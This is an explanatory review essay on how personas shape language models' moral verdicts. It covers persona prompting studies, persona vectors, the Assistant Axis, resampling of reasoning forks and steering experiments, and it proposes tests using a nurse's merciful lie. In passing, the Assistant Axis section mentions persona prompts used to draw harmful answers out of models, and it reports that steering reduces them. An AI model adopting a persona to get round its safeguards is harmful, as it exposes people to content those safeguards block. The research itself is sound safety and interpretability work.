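*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven small open models before and after post-training. It measured how much changing one attribute of a persona shifted the odds between two answers. After post-training, the average effect was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size in the base model, and the effects generally kept their direction. Post-training can therefore change how strongly a model responds to personas, at least in models of this size.

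### Whom to save and whom to blame

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks about general principles, and answers to it may not predict verdicts on specific cases. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared base models with their trained versions and found that the values that changed on a standard questionnaire didn't match those that changed in the probabilities of generated text. The average similarity between the two sets of changes was −0.10, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation.

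In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave models concrete choices instead. The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The researchers generated 10,000 such scenarios and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, with no persona and with 14 one-line personas in seven opposing pairs, such as older and younger or conservative and progressive.

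For each persona, they calculated nine preferences, such as for sparing the young over the old. Each runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no preference. The distance between two personas is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. In GPT-4o, the conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, which could mean a difference of 0.16 on all nine preferences or of 0.48 on a single one. Much of that distance came from social status, as the conservative persona favoured people of higher status and the progressive persona favoured people of lower status. Among the human participants, age and gender made the largest differences, and politics made little difference.

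The political personas were therefore closer to stereotypes than to real voters. GPT-4o's progressive persona was 1.16 away from the preferences of real progressives, whereas GPT-4o without a persona was only 0.85 away from the human participants as a whole. Naming a political side in the prompt seems to make the model exaggerate the views associated with that side. A "strict moralist" prompt might likewise produce a harsher judge of the nurse than any character the model simulates without a persona prompt. The preferences are also averages over thousands of different scenarios, so we can't tell from them whether a model gave opposite answers to the same scenario in different runs.

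In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues used disputes closer to the nurse's. They gave four models 131 real conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only conflicts in which equal numbers of human judges had blamed the poster and the other party. Each of 500 personas combined an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality, and rated every case from 1 (the poster is to blame) to 5 (the others are).

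Ideology and personality had the strongest effects. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least and authoritarian-right personas most. But in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, the average for every group of personas stayed below 3, on the side of blaming the author. The groups differed in how severely they judged the author, which does little to explain a split between approval and condemnation.

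Telling the model which party it was had a larger effect. With 100 personas, GPT-4o gave an average rating of 2.72 as an outside observer, 3.30 as the author and 1.82 as the opponent. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 2.71, 3.83 and 2.28. A model that starts one run by imagining itself in the nurse's place and another by imagining itself in the dying woman's place could therefore reach different verdicts, even if the moral character it simulates is the same in both.

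The researchers then paired personas that disagreed and had them debate for up to five rounds. The models gave their chosen rating a higher probability after the debate than before it, even when they had switched ratings. A high probability on one rating is therefore weak evidence of a character with settled views.

### Personas that give the same answers

Other experiments suggest that many personas barely differ on moral questions. Xiao and colleagues used the same 131 conflicts but described each of their 1,144 personas with 26 attributes, including hobbies, medical history and physical appearance. In all eight models, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in the moral ratings.

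Even that figure may be mostly noise. An attribute with four values and no effect would appear to explain about 0.26% of the variance among 1,144 personas by chance (3/1,143). This seems hard to reconcile with the debate study, where ideology was one of the strongest influences. The difference may be partly because the debate study reported whether differences between groups were statistically significant, and with 500 personas and 131 cases, a tiny difference can be. Each attribute also competed with 25 others in Xiao and colleagues' prompts, compared with five in the debate study, and they mostly used open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

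Some models gave nearly the same rating whatever the persona. The researchers measured how many of the five ratings a model effectively used by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares, which gives 1 if every persona chooses the same rating and 5 if all ratings are equally common. Qwen3-4B scored 1.20, about what it would score if 91% of its personas chose one rating and 9% another. On 17 of the conflicts, all 1,144 personas gave the same rating. At the other extreme, CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, scored 4.27, but the ideology in the prompt explained only 0.3% of the variance in its ratings.

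On a personality questionnaire, by contrast, the same models exaggerated the differences between personas. The models that followed their assigned traits most faithfully separated personas high and low in a trait by more than six standard deviations, whereas human groups usually differ by less than half a standard deviation. So even when a model answers convincingly as an extravert, most of a persona may have no effect on its answers about a moral conflict.

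Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) had argued earlier, in *When Prompting Fails to Sway*, that models drift back to the same values whichever persona they play, a tendency they called inertia. They built random personas from facts such as age, income, religion and occupation, then gave seven models two questionnaires about morals and values. On average, about 60% of 200 personas chose the same one of six options. Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o strongly agreed in more than 90% of their answers that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. When the researchers repeated the experiment with new sets of 200 personas, the results for each question correlated at about 0.99 with the earlier ones.

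The correlation is weaker evidence of inertia than it appears, because it compares averages over 200 personas. If individual personas' ratings of a question have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 200 ratings has a standard error of only 0.07. If the average ratings also vary across questions with a standard deviation of 0.7, the averages from two random sets of 200 personas will correlate at 0.49/(0.49 + 0.005), or 0.99. Averages from two large random samples of people would agree just as well, however much the individuals disagreed. The concentration of answers on one option is better evidence of inertia, but many people of any income or occupation would also condemn cruelty to animals.

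Later work points to partial inertia. Costa and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, and its average answers to the moral questionnaire varied between personas with a standard deviation of 0.79 points on a six-point scale. *ANIMASK* (2026) compared characters' decisions in simulated stories with the decisions the same model made without the persona. The persona moved decisions by an average of 0.12 to 0.23 steps on the study's scale in five models and by 0.03 in Gemini. Characters often appeared faithful to their personas only because the model would have made the same choice anyway. Some described themselves accurately in an interview but still acted exactly as the model did without the persona.

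*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) similarly found that when GPT-4.1 answered as real people from detailed profiles, its average answer to each question correlated at 0.77 with the human average. With those averages removed, its answers explained only 4.4% of the remaining variation between individuals. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that giving models a persona improved their predictions of human answers where people disagreed, but made them worse where people agreed. The nurse's lie is a contested case, so a persona prompt is more likely to change the verdict there than on cruelty to animals.

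### The model's share and the persona's share

If the model would often have given the same answer without the persona, it makes sense to ask how much each contributes to the result. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) built a simulated social network whose members posted and commented, each with a persona taken from a real network of AI agents. They ran the same persona on different models in different simulations to compare the effect of changing the model with that of changing the persona.

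The researchers measured how many comments each member's posts attracted. With two models in the network, the choice of model explained 10.2% of the variance and the persona 8.6%. With four models, the model explained 31.7% and the persona 5.6%. On data not used for fitting, the model still explained 32% in the four-model networks, while predictions based on the persona were less accurate than guessing the average. A classifier could also identify the model from a member's vocabulary 92% of the time but the persona only 33%, though 33% is still 14 times better than chance.

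Popularity on a social network is very different from a moral verdict, so we can't apply these percentages to the nurse. But the design would transfer easily to moral questions. A researcher could run the same gentle and strict prompts on several models. If the gentle prompt yields 95% approval on one model and 55% on another, the description alone doesn't determine the character's views, and "the gentle persona" has to mean the persona as a particular model simulates it.

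### Being able to play a character

Suppose the gentle prompt produces a rating near 6 in all 200 runs and the strict prompt a rating near 2. This would show that the model can play both characters. But because a persona prompt is also an instruction, it would be little evidence that the model was simulating either one in the runs without a persona prompt.

An undecided Assistant could follow the same instructions almost as reliably. If the chance of success with both prompts is 99% under the persona hypothesis and 95% for an undecided Assistant, then by Bayes' rule success multiplies the odds in favour of the persona hypothesis by only 1.04. Failure would be more informative. If no description of a character could make the model condemn the nurse, it would be hard to attribute the 80 condemnations to a character.

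A resemblance between a persona's answers and a model's unprompted answers is also weak evidence that the model is simulating that persona. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) found that middle-aged, native-born, centrist and Caucasian were among the demographic descriptions that changed models' answers least, and suggests that the models default to such traits. But some description in any list must come closest to the unprompted answers, even if none of the descriptions played a part in producing those answers. Likewise, a researcher with enough personas can find one to match every rating from 1 to 7.

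### The reconstruction test

A stronger test uses the persona-prompted answers to make a prediction that could fail. If the unprompted answers are a mixture, their distribution on every dilemma d should be a weighted sum of the persona-prompted distributions, with the same weights each time:

P(rating | d, no prompt) = Σₖ wₖ × P(rating | d, persona prompt k)

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The test has four steps:

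1. Write a short list of persona prompts and choose a few dozen dilemmas, before looking at the unprompted answers.
2. Collect answers to each dilemma without a persona and with each of the prompts, using the same wording, format and temperature throughout.
3. Find the weights that best reproduce the unprompted answers to half of the dilemmas.
4. Keep those weights fixed and predict the unprompted answers to the other half.

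Suppose the two prompts reproduce the gentle and strict personas from the earlier example, with 95% and 5% approval of the nurse. Unprompted approval of 59% then gives the gentle persona its weight of 0.6, but on one dilemma some weight would fit any rate between 5% and 95%. The test begins with two new cases, a teacher who raises a failing pupil's mark to save her scholarship and a landlord who evicts a family for paying late three times:

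| Dilemma | Approval, gentle prompt | Approval, strict prompt | Predicted approval, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 70% | 10% | 46% |
| Landlord | 5% | 60% | 27% |

With 200 unprompted runs for each, the results should fall within about seven percentage points of the first prediction and about six of the second. If approval rates could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, both results would fall within these ranges by chance less than 2% of the time.

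To count as evidence, the prediction should also be more accurate than simpler ones based on equal weights, the single best persona, or the same personas with their answers shuffled between dilemmas. Before making these comparisons, a researcher can check whether unprompted approval falls between the lowest and highest persona-prompted rates, as any weighted average of those rates must. In the debate study, GPT-4o's average rating without a persona was 2.86, higher than the average of any persona group. No mixture of those groups could reproduce it, though some individual personas within them may have scored higher.

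The weights should also predict the combined verdicts in the two-question test, because an undecided respondent could have the same approval rates. In the example, the mixture predicts that 40% of runs will approve of both the nurse and the teacher, compared with 27% for an undecided respondent. The researcher has already fixed all the numbers used in this prediction.

The choice of persona prompts can determine the result. The set should exclude "You are a helpful assistant", because the mixture could reproduce the unprompted answers by giving that prompt a weight of 1, which would explain nothing. Tour guides and farm workers are also poor candidates, because the competing characters in the persona selection model are versions of the Assistant. The prompts should therefore describe assistants with different moral outlooks. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) places the default Assistant towards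 one end of a direction in the model's activations, which is another reason to doubt that a blend of unrelated roles would answer as the Assistant does.

A test may fail even though the mixture is real, because the characters may be missing from the list or the prompts may exaggerate them, as the political labels did in the Moral Machine study. If the gentle character approves of the teacher 70% of the time when a prompt describes her as kind but only 50% of the time otherwise, the prediction will be wrong. Milder descriptions may help. It also helps to sample verdicts rather than ask a model to estimate them. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini estimate how personas would answer surveys, they instructed it to allow for uncertainty and generally avoid probabilities of 0 and 1, which builds some variation into every persona.

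No published study appears to have run the reconstruction test on a model's own unprompted answers, though several contain parts of it. *PICLe* (2024) assumes that a model's output is a weighted mixture of persona distributions and uses this to derive a method for eliciting a chosen persona. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (2025) learns weights for persona prompts to imitate a human population. Its weights also change with the question, which would make the test much easier to pass. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) comes closer because it tries reweighted personas on held-out survey questions, but it also aims to match human answers. For ordinary demographic personas, reweighting left nearly all the reported scores unchanged.

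Zhou and colleagues ran the closest test of prediction. They used 181 questions to learn how training changes the effect of each persona attribute, then predicted the effects on 45 new questions. A single multiplier for all attributes captured 64% to 79% of the squared size of the effects. Separate multipliers for each attribute and type of task improved the predictions in six of the seven models, but by at most about three percentage points. When they reworded the prompts, multipliers fitted to the new wording predicted better than the old ones in all six models tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt often did little harm to the predictions. Weights fitted to the nurse under one wording may therefore fail under another, even if they predict new dilemmas well, so the whole reconstruction needs to be repeated with differently worded persona prompts.

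## Looking in activations and reasoning for the character that answers

The tests so far use only a model's answers. With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can also examine what happens inside the network between the question about the nurse and the verdict. If sampled words select a gentle or strict character, some trace of that character should appear before the model writes "right" or "wrong".

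### Activations and directions

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers, called activations, for that token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per list. The activations depend on the token and all the text before it, so identical texts produce identical activations.

A direction, such as the difference between the average activations for gentle and harsh texts, is a list of numbers the same length as an activation. To measure how far a new activation lies along the direction, the researcher multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products to get the projection. For example, the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the activation (2, 1, 5) give 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2.2. A linear probe uses a similar formula, but the researcher fits the multipliers to labelled examples, such as runs that ended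 in approval and runs that did not.

Linear probes can track a judgement that changes gradually. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) stopped a model after each sentence of a story and asked it to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was from 0 to 10. Linear probes could predict these ratings from the model's activations for the story alone, and steering towards happiness changed how the ratings developed. The study examined the mood of stories rather than the character of a speaker.

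### What a mixture predicts before the verdict

All 200 runs have the same activations at the end of the prompt, so no probe trained on them can distinguish the runs that will approve of the nurse from those that won't. A probe's highest possible accuracy there is 60%, which it reaches by predicting approval every time.

Probes can be much more accurate when the prompts differ. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), a study of reasoning models' decisions to use a software tool, probes detected the decision with over 90% accuracy before the model had written any reasoning. Some prompts make a tool call much more likely than others do. A probe can learn to recognise these prompts, but that would not help it distinguish two runs of the same prompt.

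If the persona hypothesis is right, the activations at the end of the prompt should represent a blend weighted 0.6 for the gentle persona and 0.4 for the strict one. As the model samples words, the gentle persona's weight should rise in some runs and fall in others. If the model updates by Bayes' rule, its average over all runs must stay at 0.6. For example, if the weight rises to an average of 0.90 in the 60% of runs that approve, it must fall to an average of 0.15 in the 40% that disapprove, because 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6.

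A change in position during the reasoning is better evidence for a mixture of personas than an intermediate position at the end of the prompt, because a single, moderately gentle Assistant would also lie between a gentle and a strict persona at that point. If that Assistant remained the speaker throughout, its position should change little as it argued for either verdict.

### Persona vectors

To measure such movement, a researcher needs a direction for each character. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a method for finding these directions, called persona vectors. According to the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. From this, it automatically produces two groups of responses, one that shows the trait and one that does not. The persona vector is the difference between the two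 groups' average activations.

Developers can monitor a trait by tracking the projection onto the vector as the model writes. They can also steer the model with the vector to strengthen or weaken the trait, for instance when further training has made the model's character worse. Later researchers made ten vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" personality traits, and found that they could combine traits by adding vectors.

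Distances between personas in activation space also predict some behaviour. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026), Llama 3.1 70B summarised 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, from a librarian to a dragon. The ordinary Assistant then judged whether it had written each summary. The further a persona was from the Assistant, the less likely the Assistant was to identify that persona's summaries as its own, with a correlation of −0.88.

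G. also measured how surprising each token of a persona's text was to the model as the Assistant. The surprise started high and fell only as the text went on, as expected if the model were gradually inferring a different speaker. These results are correlations, and a pirate differs from the Assistant far more obviously than a strict Assistant differs from a gentle one.

### The Assistant Axis

For *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues mapped 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and consultant, in three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five prompts for each role. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Another model removed responses that didn't express the role well enough. The researchers then averaged the activations over all the tokens of the remaining responses to get a vector for each role.

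Lu and colleagues then looked for the directions along which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant lay only 3% of the way in from the professional end. On the next nine directions, it was much closer to the middle. They defined the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activation minus the average of the role vectors. This axis pointed roughly the same way as the main direction.

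The axis seems to exist before post-training. When the base version of Gemma processed the chat model's responses, its activations had nearly the same main directions as the chat model's. Both models read the same texts, which could partly explain the similarity, but steering gave further evidence. When the researchers steered two base models towards the Assistant end and had them complete "My job is to", the models described supportive professions such as therapist and consultant more often, and religious callings less often. Post-training may therefore build the Assistant largely out of helpful human characters that the base model already represents.

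Steering a chat model away from the Assistant made it adopt other identities more fully. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering toward the Assistant made the models more resistant to prompts that used a persona to obtain harmful answers. Stopping the activations from moving too far from the Assistant end reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of ability.

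A model can also move along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away when a user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous turn.

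This kind of drift can't explain why some runs approve of the nurse and others don't, since the user's message is the same in all of them. The axis can show whether either group of runs has left the Assistant persona altogether. But a gentle Assistant and a strict one could fall at the same point on it, so finding no difference there would not be evidence against a mixture. The personas' main directions also accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

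### Estimating the weights of personas

A researcher who has a vector for each candidate persona can estimate how much each one contributes to an activation. Yan and colleagues, whose weights rose in proportion to a psychopathic persona's share of the statements in a prompt, describe an activation as approximately

activation ≈ average activation + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃

Here θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the vectors of three personas, measured from their common average, and β₁, β₂ and β₃ are their weights, which add up to 1. In the main persona experiment, each prompt listed up to 128 statements by a psychopathic, science-loving or agreeable speaker and ended with "Another statement about myself:". The researchers recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the end of that line and found the weights that fitted them best. For the psychopathic speaker, the results were:

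| Statements in the prompt | Weight of the psychopathic persona | Variation explained by the three vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 16 | 0.60 | 16% |
| 64 | 0.73 | 33% |
| 128 | 0.95 | 72% |

The weight of the correct persona reached 0.96 after 128 statements, averaged over the three personas. The result was almost the same for a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

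The mixture hypothesis predicts this movement from a blend towards one persona, but the table doesn't show that the model started with an even blend. With no statements, the three prompts were identical, so the method gave each persona a weight of one third whatever the model represented. After 16 statements, the psychopathic persona already had a weight of 0.60, but that estimate is unreliable because the three vectors explained only 16% of the variation in the activations (last column). A run about the nurse contains perhaps a few sentences before its verdict, so its estimated weights could be similarly unreliable.

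Yan and colleagues could not check whether the weights matched the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. Calculating those probabilities requires the model's initial probability for each persona and the probability that each persona would make each statement, and neither is known for a pre-trained model. They could make the comparison in small networks that they trained themselves, for example on rolls of several biased dice, and there the weights closely followed the correct probabilities.

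The researchers also changed the weights inside the small networks, and the predictions moved towards the corresponding blend of dice, not just towards the most probable die. They have not yet tried this with persona vectors in a pre-trained model, so it is unknown whether the weights in the table affect what Llama writes.

### Finding where a run settles on its verdict

Resampling can show when a verdict becomes likely without any access to activations. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, took one response from GPT-3.5 and went through it token by token. At each position, they tried every token that the model had considered reasonably probable, let the model finish the text many times, and recorded the final answers. They then combined the results according to the probability of each token:

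P(answer | text so far) = Σ P(next token) × P(answer | text so far, next token)

In the nurse example, suppose the next word is equally likely to be "Compassion" or "Honesty", and approval follows in 90% of completions after "Compassion" and 30% after "Honesty". The probability of approval is 60% before that word and either 90% or 30% after it, so this is a forking point.

Using a statistical test, the researchers found abrupt changes in many responses across seven kinds of task. For one question about an actress, the most likely answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, after which the model nearly always answered Mia Sara. Some changes occurred at important words, such as the current year in a question about the British head of state. Others occurred at punctuation marks or at the choice between "that" and "who".

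The persona hypothesis gains more support if approval of the nurse falls sharply after "I have never broken a promise" than if it falls after a comma. That sentence may have selected a strict speaker, whereas a fall after a comma more likely means the model took one of two lines of argument by chance.

Later studies applied resampling to reasoning models, usually after each sentence because the models' reasoning is long. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, tested four open models on six kinds of choice, such as whether to comply with a harmful request. In ten runs, 23% to 88% of prompts led to both outcomes, depending on the model and the kind of choice. In one case, a model had a 70% chance of complying after a sentence beginning "Okay, so I need to" and a 40% chance after one beginning "Alright, so I need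 to".

The researchers sampled only ten completions after each sentence, too few to show clearly that this is an arbitrary fork. Two sets of ten would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time even if the sentences had no effect. With 100 completions, the standard error of each estimate would be about five percentage points. Sampling that many for 15 sentences in each of 20 nurse runs would take 30,000 completions.

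Looking only at places where the model is unsure of the next token takes less computation, but it can miss the important ones. In a worked example from *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a model solved a geometry problem over 67,000 characters. Its chance of reaching the correct answer varied between 62% and 100% early on, then stayed at 100%. Six of the ten forks chosen for high token uncertainty were in this later part, where the model was only choosing between equivalent wordings. The type of sentence is a better guide. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that sentences that set out a plan or dealt with uncertainty influenced the outcome more than sentences that calculated something or recalled a fact.

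It isn't always clear from a word's meaning why it caused a fork. "Alright" might be more common among relaxed, permissive speakers, and a remark about promises might only start an argument against the nurse. The researcher can check by asking about the bus driver in copies of the run made just before and just after the fork. If the word selects a speaker, it should change the likely verdict on both the nurse and the bus driver.

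### A procedure for the nurse runs

For a full test, the researcher combines resampling with activations:

1. Record the activations at the end of every sentence in all 200 runs, and mark the first sentence that reveals the verdict, even indirectly.
2. Construct vectors for a gentle and a strict Assistant from answers to other questions, before looking at the activations from the nurse runs.
3. Test whether the projections on these vectors separate approving from disapproving runs before the marked sentence.
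4. Test whether the same projections predict the verdict on the bus driver.
5. Steer along the direction from strict to gentle in new runs, and count the verdicts.

The marked sentence matters because a vector that works for detecting a finished judgement may be useless for predicting one. Kortukov and colleagues trained some probes only on final answers and others on every sentence of the response. The first group was much worse at predicting the outcome from the earlier reasoning. Persona vectors also come from completed responses, so they could fail in step 3 even if the model had already settled on a character. The researcher should therefore also train a probe on the early sentences of half the nurse runs and test it on the other half.

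The probes trained on every sentence correctly predicted whether an outcome was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases. One of the six kinds of choice resembled the nurse question. In it, the model read posts from the Reddit forum used in the debate study and either blamed or excused the poster. Most human judges had blamed the poster in all of these cases.

### What a probe can't show

An accurate probe is weak evidence for a character. With 4,096 numbers per activation and only 200 runs, a linear probe can almost always separate the runs perfectly, even if the researcher assigns the verdicts at random. The probe therefore has to predict verdicts in runs it was not trained on, and do so more accurately than always guessing approval, which is right 60% of the time.

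Even then, the probe may have learned something other than character. Approving runs probably contain more about comfort and disapproving runs more about honesty, so a probe could succeed by detecting the topic. It could also detect the mood of the text, which linear probes detected well in *Stories in Space*. If a classifier that only counts words predicts the verdict equally well, the activations add little. Step 4 helps with this problem, because a topic specific to the nurse should not predict the verdict on the bus driver.

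A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. A trace of gentleness might be in the activations without affecting the verdict. To test that, the researcher has to change the activations.

### Steering between the two characters

Since steering acts like a change in the prior odds, we can use the mixture to predict its effect. Adding 1 to the log odds of the gentle persona should raise its weight from 0.6 to 0.80 and total approval of the nurse from 59% to 77%. Subtracting 1 should lower approval to 37%. In both cases the ratings should stay near 2 and 6.

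It is hard to ensure that the vectors represent the two characters and not something they share. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, made one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They made each vector by comparing an instruction to use that framework with a neutral instruction. Another model scored every response from 0 to 1 for its use of each framework.

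In three open models, the written instructions worked as intended, raising the score for one framework and lowering the score for the other. The vectors did not. Both moved the two scores in the same way, and at the larger of the two main strengths between a twentieth and a third of the paired responses were identical word for word. A simple decomposition explains why:

Kantian vector = s + d

utilitarian vector = s − d

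The shared part, s, resembled a general request to apply some ethical framework. The part that distinguished the frameworks, d, made up only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had less in common, and when applied strongly enough, they did move responses in opposite directions. The method can separate some pairs of characters but not others.

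For the nurse, the researcher should compare approval under the gentle and strict vectors. If both raise it from 59% to 70%, neither result is evidence of a particular character. Steering along the difference between the vectors removes the part they share. When Xu and Sun did this with their two frameworks, it produced 25% to 40% of the effect of the written instructions before text quality fell too far. Random directions also changed the scores somewhat, so the nurse study needs random vectors of the same length for comparison.

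How steering is measured also matters. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) looked for places inside a model where it begins to reason from a utilitarian or a duty-based perspective. They measured steering by the probability that the next word would be "deontological" or "utilitarian", partly because free text is hard to score. Xu and Sun tested a direction of the same type on free text. At its normal strength, the direction had about a tenth of the effect of prompting. A change in a single word's probability may therefore be weak evidence about the reasoning or verdict that follows.

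One dilemma isn't enough for the steering test either. In *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026), steering a model towards antisocial traits didn't change its answers to five trolley-type dilemmas, but it reversed its answers to three others in which a person benefits from their own harmful act, such as hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. If steering towards gentleness has no effect on the nurse, the researcher should try it on other dilemmas before concluding that the direction is unrelated to moral character.

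Researchers can also steer a model by selecting among sentences it writes, without adding anything to the activations. Kortukov and colleagues had the model write several versions of each sentence, used a probe to predict where each would lead, and kept the version that best favoured the chosen outcome. In Qwen3-14B, selecting for excuses for the Reddit posters raised their rate from 70% to 88%, and selecting against them lowered it to 33%. Because the model wrote every sentence, the text stayed close to what it might have produced anyway. In the nurse study, a researcher could select sentences by their projection onto the strict-to-gentle axis and compare the results with random selection.

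Even if either kind of steering succeeds, the result could come from a single undecided Assistant that has become more lenient, so the steered runs also need the two-question test. If there are two characters, about 9.5% of runs should still give mixed verdicts on the nurse and the bus driver.

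## How training changes which characters answer

Training changes how likely each character is to answer in every conversation, whereas a persona cue or a steering vector does so only in the conversation where it is used. According to the persona selection model, pre-training supplies the range of characters and post-training narrows it. The same split of 120 approvals and 80 disapprovals of the nurse therefore means different things in a base model and a chat model.

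### Base models as mixtures of speakers

A base model learns from text by many people, who disagree about merciful lies. If a researcher formats the nurse's story as a forum post and lets the base model write the first reply, the prompt doesn't determine who is replying. To predict such replies well, the model has to produce approving and disapproving ones about as often as people write them.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express this as an equation:

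p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) × p(z | c) dz

Here c is the conversation so far, u is the next message, and z is the state of the person writing it, including passing emotions and goals. This is the mixture equation again, with an integral instead of a sum because speakers vary continuously. Two components of the mixture could therefore represent the same person in two moods. Kang and colleagues call a model that fits this equation a persona mixture model. Pre-training pushes a model towards this form because its average loss on the next token is lowest when its probabilities match those of the text. An exact match would require ideal training and text that represents people fairly.

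To test the idea, they compared seven open base models with their post-trained versions. Each model wrote the next message of a human speaker, eight times per conversation. The conversations came from five collections: Reddit threads, two sets of chats between people and chatbots, and two sets of dialogues about bookings and travel plans. One measure was perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a model. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Another measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many of the eight messages effectively differ in meaning. On Reddit, three of the pairs had these results:

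| Model | Perplexity of human messages | Perplexity of its own messages | Effective number of different messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 6.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B, post-trained | 13.4 | 10.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, post-trained | 32.2 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

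After post-training, the Qwen models assigned much lower probability to human messages and high probability to their own. The effective number of different messages fell on all five collections in all six pairs of base and post-trained models with full results. Other measures had exceptions. On the booking dialogues, for example, two post-trained Qwen2.5 models matched the overall distribution of human messages slightly better than their base versions did. The base models didn't reproduce the human distribution exactly either. If they had, they would have assigned the same average probability to human messages as to their own.

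Part of the difference may come from the prompts. The base models received only the conversation, while the post-trained models were also told to continue it as the user. In one travel dialogue, the other speaker opened by asking how the user was. The human and the base model both replied with a short greeting, but the post-trained model immediately asked for outdoor seating and places that took precautions against COVID, which were on its list of assigned preferences. A model can lose variety by following its instructions too closely, even if it could still represent many speakers.

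None of the five collections includes requests for moral verdicts, and speakers with the same values can produce varied messages. The results make a mixture of characters a natural first hypothesis for a base model, but the researcher needs the two-question test to show that the speaker who condemns the nurse also condemns the bus driver.

### Two people from one description

Kang and colleagues also argue that contradictory answers from a base model are often not mistakes, because a short description fits many people and each run can continue as a different person.

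Suppose the prompt identifies the speaker only as a retired schoolteacher. In one run, the teacher approves of the nurse and mentions caring for a dying mother. In another, the teacher is a lay preacher who condemns every lie. The runs contradict each other, but the model has correctly represented a group whose members disagree. The new details exist only in the text of each run, so a researcher who wants to know what the preacher thinks of the bus driver has to keep the preacher's earlier words in the prompt. Kang and colleagues recommend using long life stories to define the speaker more firmly.

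This suggests a test for base models. A researcher could write 20 life stories of retired schoolteachers, none of which mentions lying or illness, and ask the model about the nurse 50 times after each. If the split came from different people with firm views, some stories should give approval rates near 100% and others near 0%, even if the average stays at 60%. If every story gives about 60%, either the split exists within each simulated person or the stories leave out whatever determines the verdict.

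The argument is weaker for a chat model. All 200 runs nominally have the same speaker, the Assistant, which developers have described through an entire course of training rather than in one line. Two Assistants with opposite views of the nurse can both fit that description only if training did not settle the question.

### What post-training does to the weights

Developers want an assistant to behave consistently, so post-training should concentrate the weight on a narrow set of similar characters. If post-training works like Bayes' rule, slight preferences compound. Suppose the gentle persona starts with a weight of 0.6 and the strict one with 0.4, and each training episode favours the strict one by a ratio of 1.01. After 100 independent episodes, the gentle persona's weight is 0.36. After 1,000, it is below 0.0001. An even split is therefore harder to explain after post-training, unless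 the episodes hardly distinguish the two characters or the evidence for each nearly cancels out.

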